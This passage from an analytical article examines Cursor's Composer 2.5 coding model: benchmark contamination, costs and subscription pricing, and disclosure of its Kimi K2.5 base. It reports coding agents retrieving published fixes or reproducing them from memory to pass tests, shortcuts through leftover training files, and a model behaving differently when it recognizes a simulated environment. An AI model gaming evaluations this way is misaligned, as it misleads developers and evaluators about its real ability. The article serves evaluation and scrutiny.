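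The published audit covers only Opus 4.8, so there is no figure for how many of Composer 2.5's successes relied on a retrieved fix. Running the same auditing agent on Composer's rollouts would help show how much of its score drop came from losing access to published answers and how much from losing access to documentation. The small drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that documentation matters little for these tasks, at least for that model. In a similar result, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent on CAIS's restricted copy of SWE-bench Pro, compared with the 53.4 percent Anthropic had reported, although the two tests used different harnesses.

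The size of the drop also depends on the agents' instructions. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor prepared its test environments before SWE-bench's makers removed later project history from theirs, so a test with the updated environments should leak less. However, the update would mainly prevent agents from finding fixes in the project's history, and Opus 4.8 mostly retrieved them from the web.

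Cursor did not publish sealed scores for Composer 2. At launch, Composer 2.5's standard score on SWE-bench Multilingual was 6.1 points higher than Composer 2's, but nobody outside Cursor can tell how much of that improvement would remain in a sealed test.

### What this means for the Coding Agent Index

The sealed results matter for the most favorable outside test of Composer 2.5, the first version of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. Composer 2.5 gained a total of 40 points over Composer 2 across the index's three components, and 35 of those points came from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, a subset of SWE-bench Pro.

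Known fixes may have contributed to that gain if the agents could reach them during the test. Neither Artificial Analysis' launch analysis nor its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies whether agents working on this subset had access to the internet or the projects' later history. The version history first lists checks for reward hacking in August 2026, after Artificial Analysis had dropped the subset. Artificial Analysis may still have restricted access in May, so the sealed results are a reason to question the 35-point gain but do not show that it was inflated.

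For a rough estimate, suppose Composer 2.5 had access to published answers on the subset and would lose the same share of its score there without them as on the full benchmark. Its subset score would fall from 47 percent to 34, and its index score from 62 to about 58. If it lost the full 20.7 points instead, its index score would be about 55. Both results would still be well above Composer 2's 48, though Composer 2 and the rivals might also lose points in a sealed test. Composer 2.5's loss could also be larger, because the subset was selected for difficulty and a known fix helps more on tasks the model could not solve without it.

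Much of the gain could also come from better programming. Composer 2.5 improved by 11 points on CursorBench, whose tasks have no published fixes, so it did become better at some kinds of programming. But a gain mostly on tasks with published fixes could also come from the model getting better at finding those fixes.

Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times since.

| Version | Introduced | Software engineering component | Other relevant changes |
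|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2026 | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE | |
| 1.4 | August | DeepSWE | Attempts flagged for reward hacking score zero |
| 1.5 | September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Harder command-line tasks |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 | New grading for codebase questions |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Command-line graders that are harder to manipulate |

Unlike Cursor's sealed harness, the current version gives agents internet access on FrontierCode tasks, but a program scans each rollout for signs that the agent opened the original pull request or copied its code. Clear cases score zero, and a language model reviews doubtful ones. A similar review covers the command-line tasks, where an agent that searches for the solution, fails to find it and then works it out keeps its score. Agents can therefore read documentation, which sealing prevents, but unlike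 sealing, this method depends on how well the reviewer recognizes copying.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE, which replaced the SWE-bench Pro subset in June, avoids the problem by using tasks with no published fix. The startup Datacurve had people write 113 tasks for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects. The agents have no internet access. For each task, Datacurve wrote a program that checks how the finished code behaves, so a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like the reference solution.

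*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the DeepSWE tasks as drawn from private codebases, but Datacurve's own *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* describes them as new tasks set in public codebases. A model may therefore have seen the project during training, but it can't have seen the solution. Datacurve also reports that the prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, while the solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

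GPT-5.5 scored 70 percent on DeepSWE and Opus 4.7 scored 54, each with a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, according to Datacurve's launch results as reproduced by the automated news site Machine Herald (2026). In May, Artificial Analysis had placed the same two models within a point of each other. The wider gap fits Cursor's finding that OpenAI's models depended less on known fixes, but the tasks and harnesses also changed, and either could have favored GPT-5.5.

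Composer 2.5 is not among the nine models in those results. Datacurve runs every model on its leaderboard through the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and Cursor offers no API that would let outsiders connect Composer 2.5 to it. Composer 2.5 would have to be tested on DeepSWE inside Cursor's own software, so its score would not be directly comparable with the others.

The model in the table closest to Composer 2.5 is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which solved 24 percent. It is the successor to Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from. Its score is a poor guide to how Composer 2.5 would do, because Cursor's training had roughly doubled Kimi K2.5's CursorBench score. But it does suggest that any strong result for Composer on DeepSWE would have to come mostly from Cursor's training and harness. Datacurve has no model of its own in the table, but as a startup it has an interest in showing that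 its benchmark is better than the established ones.

### Cognition's tests

Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and competes directly with Cursor. In June 2026 it released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare, and Cognition keeps the tasks private.

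Even working code scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on, such as leaving unrelated files alone. Otherwise, it earns points for qualities such as readability. In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only part of the message.

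Unlike DeepSWE, FrontierCode includes existing development work. Maintainers chose some tasks from chains of related pull requests and others from freely written requests, so parts of some solutions may be public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use.

When Cognition launched SWE-1.7 in July 2026, it compared the new model with Composer 2.5. Tenobrus (2026), a commentator on X, observed that Composer 2.5 looked "pretty terrible" for its price in Cognition's tests but very good in Cursor's. The user pants2 said the same on Hacker News, in the thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*. Both comments describe a chart and give no scores, so they suggest that Composer did much worse in Cognition's tests but don't show by how much.

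The same user suggested that each company trains and tests its model on records of its own customers' sessions, so each model does best on its own company's benchmark. This fits CursorBench, which comes from the work of Cursor's engineers, better than FrontierCode, whose tasks were created by outside maintainers. But Cognition decided which tests to show and how to run Composer, and it had as much reason to favor SWE-1.7 as Cursor had to favor Composer. Poor results for Composer from Cognition therefore deserve about as much caution as good ones from Cursor.

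### A test of secure code

Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether agents write code that is secure as well as functional. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects and covers 77 types of vulnerability. A solution counts as functional if it passes the ordinary tests for the task, and as secure if it also passes tests for the vulnerability.

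In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 first scored 78.3 percent for functional code and 16.3 percent for secure code. Endor Labs then found errors in its own scoring and signs of cheating that its checks had missed. Correcting for these lowered the scores to 75.4 and 14.0 percent. The corrected scores are consistent with 135 functional and 25 secure solutions out of 179, but not with any whole number of solutions out of 200 equally weighted tasks.

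The scoring errors arose because Endor Labs counted failed tests without checking which ones failed. In one task, the only security test failed, but the solution counted as secure because the total number of failures stayed within the limit allowed for unreliable tests. In the updated scoring, Endor Labs checks the results of the security tests specifically.

The new checks also covered two ways of recovering a fix that Cursor's sealed harness might not stop. An agent can find a repaired copy of the code in the software installed in its environment, much as Composer 2.5 found leftover files during training, or a model can reproduce a fix from memory. Compagna cites solutions that repeated long comments from the original repair word for word, or included the official identifier of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned. Memory accounted for 137 of the 182 confirmed cases across all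 agents.

Endor Labs confirmed seven cases for Composer 2.5, compared with 28 for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Composer's functional score fell by 2.9 points after the rescoring, far less than its drop on SWE-bench Pro. One likely reason is that Endor Labs prohibited searching the web for fixes and using project history from the start, so the first score already excluded much of what Cursor's retest removed. The wording of the instructions may also matter, since Cursor found that it affects how often agents look for known fixes.

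Several models ran in Cursor's harness, which makes their scores easier to compare.

| Model in Cursor | Functional | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 75.4% | 14.0% |

About four in five of Composer 2.5's working solutions left the vulnerability open, compared with a little over seven in ten of GPT-5.5's. With about 179 tasks, GPT-5.5's 10-point lead over Composer in secure solutions is unlikely to be chance, but Opus 4.7's 4.4-point lead could be. Composer gained no visible advantage from being tested in the same harness Cursor had trained it in.

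Endor Labs has a commercial interest in low security scores because it sells a product meant to make AI-written code safer and advertises it beside the results. According to Sacra's *Endor Labs*, Cursor is also a customer, so Endor Labs has some reason not to single out Composer. Newer models have improved the record only slightly. *Claude Fable 5*, a later Endor Labs post, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 set a new high for secure code when run in Cursor but still scored below 30 percent.

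## Price and cost per task

Composer 2.5 has two versions, Standard and Fast. Fast is the default and costs six times as much as Standard for new input and for output. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists the following prices per million tokens for both versions and for the two rivals from the launch chart.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 Standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
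| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |

Cached input is text the model processed at an earlier step. The provider keeps the results, so reading the text again takes much less computation. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens for new input that it stores for reuse. Cursor lists no such charge for Composer.

For new input and output, Standard costs 10% as much as Opus 4.7, and Fast costs 60% as much. For cached input, Standard costs 40% as much as Opus 4.7, and Fast costs the same.

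At launch, Cursor described Fast as cheaper than the fast versions of other leading models. It is cheaper than the fast mode of Opus 4.7, which costs $30 for input and $150 for output. But Digital Applied (2026) noted on the day of the release that Fast's price had doubled since Composer 2.

### One session in both versions

Cached input matters so much because the harness resends the growing conversation at every step. Suppose a session starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 400 tokens and a tool returns 600, so the next input is 1,000 tokens longer. Over n steps, the model reads a total of

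15,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. For 40 steps, that is 1.38 million. Only 54,000 of them are new, and the other 1,326,000 are repeats that the cache can supply. The model writes 16,000 tokens.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 Standard | $0.027 | $0.265 | $0.040 | $0.332 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $0.162 | $0.663 | $0.240 | $1.065 |
| Opus 4.7 | $0.338 | $0.663 | $0.400 | $1.401 |
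| GPT-5.5 | $0.270 | $0.663 | $0.480 | $1.413 |

In this session, Fast costs 3.2 times as much as Standard. Standard costs about a quarter as much as Opus 4.7, and Fast costs about three quarters as much.

The example assumes that the cache works at every step. Without any caching, Standard would cost $0.73 and Fast $4.38. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, a July 2026 version of the firm's index page, warns that cache use can vary considerably with how a provider routes requests, which can change the real cost.

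The example also assumes that every model uses the same number of steps and tokens, but real models differ. Extra steps are expensive because the model rereads a longer history at each one. Doubling the steps from 40 to 80 would more than triple the tokens read, to 4.36 million. On CursorBench, Opus 4.7 at maximum effort took more than twice as many steps per task as Composer 2.5, so the difference in cost per task can be much larger than the difference in price per token.

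### Measured costs

Artificial Analysis and Cursor have both published average costs per task, calculated from token prices. In the May 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task in Standard and $0.44 in Fast. Cursor's CursorBench table from July lists a single figure, $0.55. This figure is probably based on Standard prices, because Composer 2 cost almost the same, $0.56, with similar token use. Fast prices doubled between the two models, so at those prices Composer 2.5 should have cost much more than Composer 2.

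The last two columns show how many times as much each rival cost. The result for Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Cursor's command-line tool comes from the June 9 snapshot in Amplifying's *Cursor*.

| Test | Rival and effort setting | Rival's cost | Compared with Standard | Compared with Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.7, maximum | $4.10 | 59 times | 9 times |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.5, extra high | $4.82 | 69 times | 11 times |
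| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.7, medium, in Cursor | $1.47 | 21 times | 3 times |
| CursorBench | Opus 4.7, maximum | $11.02 | 20 times | Not published |
| CursorBench | Opus 4.7, extra high | $7.11 | 13 times | Not published |
| CursorBench | GPT-5.5, extra high | $4.37 | 8 times | Not published |
| CursorBench | GPT-5.5, medium | $2.22 | 4 times | Not published |

In the same test, Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost about 9 times as much per task as Composer 2.5 Fast and about 59 times as much as Composer 2.5 Standard. Opus's effort setting matters almost as much as the choice between Fast and Standard. At medium effort, Opus scored about two points below Composer 2.5 and cost roughly a third of what it did at maximum. The fairest comparison for a developer is with the cheapest rival setting that does the job. By that comparison, Composer's advantage is much smaller than the "~10-60x" in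 Artificial Analysis' headline.

### Why $0.07 is probably too low

Amplifying's copy of the data also includes token counts, which are too high for the reported costs. Even if all of Standard's 1.4 million tokens per task had been cached input, the cheapest kind, they would have cost $0.28 at Cursor's prices, four times the reported $0.07. Fast's 1.6 million tokens would have cost at least $0.80, compared with the reported $0.44.

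The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out Composer's cached input. Fast's reported cost is about six times Standard's, which matches the price ratio for new input and output. If cached input had made up much of the bill, the ratio would have been closer to the 3.2 in the invented session. That session also has 1.4 million tokens, and without the charge for cached input it would cost $0.07 in Standard and $0.40 in Fast, very close to the reported figures.

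The same gap does not appear for Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Cursor's tool. It used 1.5 million tokens, which would cost at least $0.75, so the reported $1.47 is high enough to include new input and output. A later change in Composer's prices probably does not explain the gap either, since CodeJam's *How much is Composer 2.5 subsidized in Cursor?*, written after about a month of use, gives the same cached prices as Cursor's current list.

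Artificial Analysis says its costs include discounted cached input where applicable, but it has not publicly explained the Composer figures. Amplifying could also have copied the token counts incorrectly, although they are close to those of other models in the same harness. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis began combining token counts with live measurements of each model's cache hit rate.

If the token counts are right, Opus 4.7 at maximum effort cost at most 15 times as much as Standard and 5 times as much as Fast. At medium effort in Cursor's tool, it cost at most about 5 times as much as Standard and twice as much as Fast. Cursor's figure of $0.55 per task is therefore a better guide to Standard's cost than the more widely quoted $0.07. Cursor sells Composer, but its calculation explicitly includes cached input and gives the less favorable figure.

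### What subscribers pay

Many developers pay for a subscription instead of individual tokens, and subscriptions favor Composer more than the price list does. According to Cursor's *Usage and limits*, the company's older plans, which existing customers can keep, include one monthly allowance for Cursor's own models and another for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at the providers' prices.

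Cursor staff said in the forum thread *Clarification needed* that the second allowance is $20, $70 or $400, depending on the plan. They would not give the size of the first, saying only that it grows with the plan, in *Question about First-party models pool limits*.

Users have tried to estimate from their own bills how much usage a subscription includes. CodeJam, a programmer's blog, estimated that the $20 plan provided about ten times its price in Composer 2.5 usage, or roughly $200 at list prices. Buying $20 of extra usage would therefore add only 10 percent, while a second $20 subscription would double the total, so CodeJam recommended the second subscription to anyone who needed more. The estimate covers the month after the release, and Cursor doubled the allowance for the first week, so a normal month may have provided somewhat less.

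Another user's figures also point to a large subsidy. In *Cursor's $20 plan offers the best value for month*, DeepakNess reported using almost 320 million Composer 2.5 tokens in a little over a week and had used 54 percent of the $20 plan's monthly limits. Those tokens would have cost $64 at the lowest possible rate. In July, Cursor doubled the allowance for its own models on most self-serve plans and set no end date for the increase, according to a staff reply in *Now Available 2x Included Usage*.

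Since October 12, 2026, new customers have bought a combined plan for Cursor, the chatbot Grok and the social network X. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) promises at least twice as much coding usage with the company's own models as the comparable Cursor plan. The paid plans cost $8, $30, $100 or $200 a month and include a weekly allowance shared by Composer, the Grok models and the Grok apps.

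The new plans include no usage of outside models. Subscribers to the $30 plan and above can buy it at list price with prepaid credit, but those on the $8 plan can't use outside models at all. Until subscribers use up their weekly allowance, another Composer task costs them nothing extra, while a Claude task costs its full price. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises teams to check their costs before giving up an old plan. A team that relies mainly on outside models could lose more from having no allowance for them than it gains from the larger allowance for Cursor's models.

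On team and enterprise plans, Cursor charges an extra $0.25 per million tokens, including cached input, for most outside models but not for Composer. In the invented session, this would raise the cost of Opus 4.7 from $1.40 to $1.75.

### Complaints about the Fast default

Some developers found their bills surprisingly high for such a cheap model. i-SCOOP reported that early commenters on Hacker News were trying to understand why their costs had risen after they changed plans or used the default version. Cursor staff explained in *Has something changed with composer 2.5?* that the price per token stays the same when the included allowance runs out, but each request then appears as a separate charge, so spending seems to jump.

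Other complaints concerned Fast switching itself back on. In *Default model resets to Composer 2.5 Fast*, JoaoBoing reported in mid-2026 that the editor kept returning to Fast after restarts and in new chats. A Cursor employee replied that the company deliberately steers users toward Fast because it considers this the best experience, but also confirmed a bug. When a team reached its spending limit, Cursor moved new chats to Composer 2.5 without preserving the user's choice to turn Fast off, so those chats used the more expensive version.

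A similar bug affected subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. In *Cursor is using Composer 2.5 Fast instead of normal mode*, staff confirmed that when the main model was expensive, the subagent for exploring a codebase used Fast even with Fast turned off. Users of the command-line tool reported the same kind of switch in *CLI subagents changing model to composer 2.5 fast mode by itself*.

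One subscriber in the first of those threads said that a $200 budget for extra usage, which normally lasted a month, had run out in about ten days, and another $100 had run out in about an hour. Cursor offered to review the account for a possible credit. The bug may not explain the whole amount, since $100 would pay for more than 90 Fast sessions like the hypothetical one. The subscriber's main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also expensive.

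Whether Fast is worth its price depends on whether someone is waiting for the result. In Artificial Analysis' test, Fast took 6.7 minutes per task, compared with 9.3 for the standard version. At the hypothetical session's extra cost of $0.73, saving those 2.6 minutes costs about $17 per hour. That is low compared with a programmer's wages if the programmer has nothing else to do, but it is poor value for an agent working in the background. Bugs in Cursor overrode the choice of users who had already made one.

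### Building SQLite with teams of agents

Cursor also used Composer 2.5 in a much larger cost experiment, described in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026). It had teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust, using only the documentation, with no source code or internet access. Planner agents divided the job into tasks, and worker agents carried them out. Some teams used one model for both roles, and others paired a stronger planner with Composer 2.5 as the worker.

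The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the total costs.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Using Composer 2.5 for the workers cut the cost by 74 percent with Opus 4.8 as the planner and by 89 percent with Fable 5. Both mixed teams eventually passed the entire test suite, which Cursor had hidden from the agents. Fable 5 used fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8, but its workers used far more to finish the job, so the cost of Composer's work also depends on which model plans it.

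The workers cost $411 in the team of Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5, and $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 team. Token counts published by The Decoder suggest that this gap came more from the number of tokens used than from the price per token, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to pricing. The GPT-5.5 team used 14.7 billion tokens in total and the mixed team 2.6 billion. Workers accounted for at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run, and Composer's tokens cost at least $0.20 per million, so GPT-5.5's workers must have used about five to eight times as many tokens as Composer's, at roughly three to five times the average price.

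The experiment supports using Composer 2.5 for well-defined pieces of a large job. Cursor published no run in which Composer planned the job, so the experiment doesn't show that it could. Each cost appears to come from a single run, so chance could account for some of the differences. SQLite's source code is public, and the models may have memorized parts of it during training, which would make the job easier than writing a new program of the same size.

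### Prices in December 2026

Composer 2.5's token prices have not changed since its release. Cursor still calls it "our most price efficient coding model" on its product page.

Competing models have become much cheaper, especially for cached input. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, and its cached input costs $0.20, the same as Composer 2.5 Standard's. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, with cached input at $0.10. The invented session would cost $0.43 with Sonnet 5.5 and about $0.06 with OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with $0.33 for Composer 2.5 Standard and $1.07 for Fast. The models would take different numbers of steps and write different numbers of tokens, so the real costs would differ. Still, a developer who leaves Composer 2.5 on its default setting can no longer assume it is the cheap option.

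## What Cursor has and has not disclosed about the training

Cursor named the base model for Composer 2.5 on the day of its release. It had not named the base model for Composer 2 when it launched that model two months earlier, and a user discovered what it was.

### The Composer 2 launch

Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own model in its launch post of March 19, 2026, and did not mention Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer known on X as Fynn discovered the connection between the two models within hours. Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record what an application sends and receives over the internet. One request contained an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". In a post that drew 2.6 million views, Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and quickly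 blocked it again.

The discovery also raised the question of whether Cursor had complied with Kimi K2.5's license. The license allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name in its interface. According to besthub.dev, a site that summarizes other publications, Cursor's revenue is more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is about eight times the revenue threshold. The same site reports that Moonshot AI's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, publicly demanded that Cursor comply with the license and pay.

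Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, replied on March 20. In the post reproduced by Dataconomy, he said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, which was why its test results were so different. He also said Cursor was following the license. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that he first mentioned only "an open-source base" and named Kimi K2.5 when pressed. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reported on March 23 that co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor promised to name the base model next time.

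Moonshot AI then congratulated Cursor in a statement, preserved by Willison (2026), which said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". According to DeepakNess's blog post *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, people at Moonshot had complained before they knew about the arrangement, and they deleted the complaint after Cursor explained it to them privately. DeepakNess concludes that nobody was in the wrong.

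Moonshot's statement is strong evidence for Cursor's position on the license, because Moonshot was the party with a right to complain. But the statement does not give the terms of the partnership, so outsiders cannot tell whether those terms waived the requirement to display Kimi's name. VentureBeat still thought Cursor might not have met that requirement at first.

The criticism of Cursor's silence is better supported. VentureBeat points out that investors valued the company at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and that some government and business customers care whether a model comes from China. This suggests a motive for the silence but does not prove it was deliberate. Sanger called it a "miss", which implies an oversight, but Cursor had also declined to say what Composer 1 was built on.

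Cursor corrected the record quickly, publishing a technical report before the end of March that named Kimi K2.5 and explained why Cursor chose it. Rush thanked the Kimi team in the summary. That month, a Hacker News user, kgeist, complained that a new Cursor post still left Kimi out, and asked how much credit Fireworks deserved for the training. The complaint seems to be about the post on learning from live users. The results in that post came from Composer 1.5, which predates the switch to Kimi K2.5. According to the technical report, Fireworks ran the model to generate rollouts, while Cursor built the trainer and the simulated environments, which partly answers the question about credit.

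### What changed with Composer 2.5

Cursor's launch post, forum announcement and product page for Composer 2.5 all name Kimi K2.5. Zhijian Jun noted in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* that the company had kept its promise. Whether Cursor owes Moonshot more than this, such as displaying the model's name in the editor, still depends on the unpublished agreement.

Cursor also published a chart that divides the computation used to train the model among three sources. Zhijian Jun gives the shares as 7.5 percent for Kimi K2, 7.5 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 85 percent for Cursor's own training. Artificial Analysis also reported the 85 percent figure, attributing it to Cursor.

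The rise from 75 to 85 percent looks small, but it means that Cursor's computation nearly doubled. If Cursor's share of the total is s, its computation relative to the base model's is

s / (1 − s)

Cursor's part was 3 times the base's for Composer 2 and about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. Both models have the same base, so Cursor's part grew by a factor of about 1.9. This estimate is rough because Robinson put the base's share of Composer 2 at "about a quarter". If the true share was between 20 and 30 percent, the factor was between 1.4 and 2.4.

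It is also unclear how much of this training was new. If Cursor continued from Composer 2's weights, the 85 percent would include Composer 2's training, and the new training would have used about 2.7 times as much computation as the base model. If Cursor started again from Kimi K2.5, all of the training would be new, at 5.7 times the base model's computation.

Cursor may have estimated the equal shares for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot's published token counts. Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in the first round and about 15 trillion in the second, so the two rounds took nearly the same computation. Such an estimate would slightly overstate Cursor's share because it would leave out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that Moonshot did afterwards.

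The same numbers allow a rough estimate of the absolute amount, which Cursor has not published. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For 32 billion active parameters and 30.5 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴

operations for the base model. Cursor's part would then be about 3.3 × 10²⁵, and the total about 3.9 × 10²⁵. This assumes that Cursor's chart compares arithmetic operations. If it compares hours of GPU time or money, the estimate could be far off, because chips differ in speed and reinforcement learning often uses them less efficiently than pretraining does.

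### What the share says about the model's ability

The ability gained per unit of computation varies by training stage. The model learns from every token it reads in pretraining, but reinforcement learning may take hundreds of thousands of tokens to produce a single reward. Cursor's high share therefore partly reflects how much computation reinforcement learning needs.

The base model's scores show how poorly compute and ability match. The figures for Kimi K2.5 below come from Cursor's own harness.

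| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2.5 | Kimi's score as a share of Composer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 50% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% | 69.3% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 79.8% | 82% |

Kimi K2.5, the base model, scores between half and four fifths as high as Composer 2.5, although it accounts for about 15 percent of the total computation. This shows that the base model could already solve many of the tasks. The score ratios don't measure its share of Composer 2.5's ability, however, because the last points on a benchmark are usually harder to gain than the first.

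Robinson's argument that Cursor's extra computation explains why Composer 2's test results differ from Kimi K2.5's is also better supported on some benchmarks than on others. Composer 2 scored 25 points above Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench and 14 points above it on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, while Moonshot reported 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the two models' performance on that benchmark as similar.

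Subtracting one score from another does not separate the two companies' contributions, because each depends on the other. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. A network with random weights would never repair a codebase, so it would earn no useful reward from Cursor's training. Without that training, Kimi K2.5 would still be a working coding agent, but a weaker one.

The 85 percent figure supports the narrower claim that Composer 2.5 is much more than a lightly adjusted copy of Kimi K2.5. Fynn correctly described Composer 2's origin, but the word "just" understated how much training Cursor had added.

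### What Cursor has not published

Cursor disclosed the base model earlier for Composer 2.5 than for Composer 2, but published less about the training.

| Matter | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named after the launch | Named at the launch |
| Pretraining data | "Code-dominated" mix, no sources | No description |
| Model that created the synthetic tasks | Not named | Not named |
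| Amount of computation | Cursor's share only | Cursor's share only |
| Ablations | A few | None |
| Technical report | 23 pages | None |
| Safety evaluation or system card | None in the report | None in the launch post |

The role of users' code in the training is only partly clear. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company does not train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editing actions and use them to train its models. ConductAtlas, a site that archives such policies, recorded the same wording on September 9, 2026.

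This policy sets out what Cursor may do but doesn't cover what it did for any particular model. Jackson and colleagues give the clearest account of actual use. They describe collecting billions of tokens from user interactions for each round of live training. Cursor has not said whether Composer 2.5 learned from users' sessions, or how much of its data came from them.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out that Cursor did not name the model that generated the synthetic tasks. The choice matters because that model determines what Composer practices, and tasks it cannot generate will be missing from the training. Cursor's product page links to a post about using earlier versions of Composer to set up and check training environments. Cursor may also have used them to create the tasks, but the page does not say so.

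Cursor has described the amount of computation used in training only in multiples and shares. Sanger described the training added to Kimi K2.5 as a fourfold increase in scale, and Elon Musk said that Composer 2.5 was "partially trained on Colossus 2", SpaceXAI's computing center. Neither gave a number of GPUs or hours. Cursor disclosed more about the hardware for Composer 2, naming the type of GPU and saying that the main run used GPUs in three regions.

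Rush says the Composer 2 report includes ablations of the training recipe. The most informative one, on the small Qwen model, linked better code prediction to higher reward. For other choices, such as keeping rollouts that ran over the length limit, the report gives the conclusion without the measurements. Cursor published no ablations for Composer 2.5.

The lack of a safety evaluation is the largest gap. Cursor's private tests of Composer 2's behavior covered matters such as whether the agent edits code when a developer has only asked a question, but not whether it would help write malware, follow malicious instructions hidden in a file, or take harmful actions outside its task. An agent that runs commands on a developer's computer could do damage in all these ways.

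Cursor did disclose some behavior that such an evaluation would examine. The Composer 2.5 post describes the two shortcuts the model took using leftover files, and Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model sometimes recognizes a simulated environment and behaves differently there than in real use. Cursor has not published how often the released model does either.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, normally release a major model with a system card, a document that reports tests of dangerous abilities, misuse and unwanted behavior. Cursor's product page lists no such document for Composer 2.5.

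The two larger companies disclose much less than Cursor about how they build their models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the number of parameters, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the length penalty and the number formats. It uses price as a substitute for the rivals' computation because it had no comparable figures for them. Cursor's disclosures are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to reproduce the training, but a system card is more useful for deciding whether an agent is safe to use.

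### Little criticism of the newer disclosures

Cursor's disclosures about Composer 2.5 drew far less criticism than those about Composer 2. On release day, Digital Applied raised the question of Cursor's compliance with the license's attribution clause. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* noted the missing details without accusing Cursor of hiding anything. Cursor does not appear to have replied publicly to either.

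One likely reason is that Cursor had already answered the question that caused the anger in March. The remaining gaps, such as missing ablations, are also common in the industry and less newsworthy than a hidden model name.

### The European rule on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too.

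The test is whether its changes significantly affect how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the computation spent on the modification. If C is that amount and B is the training computation of the original model, the criterion is

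C / B > 1/3

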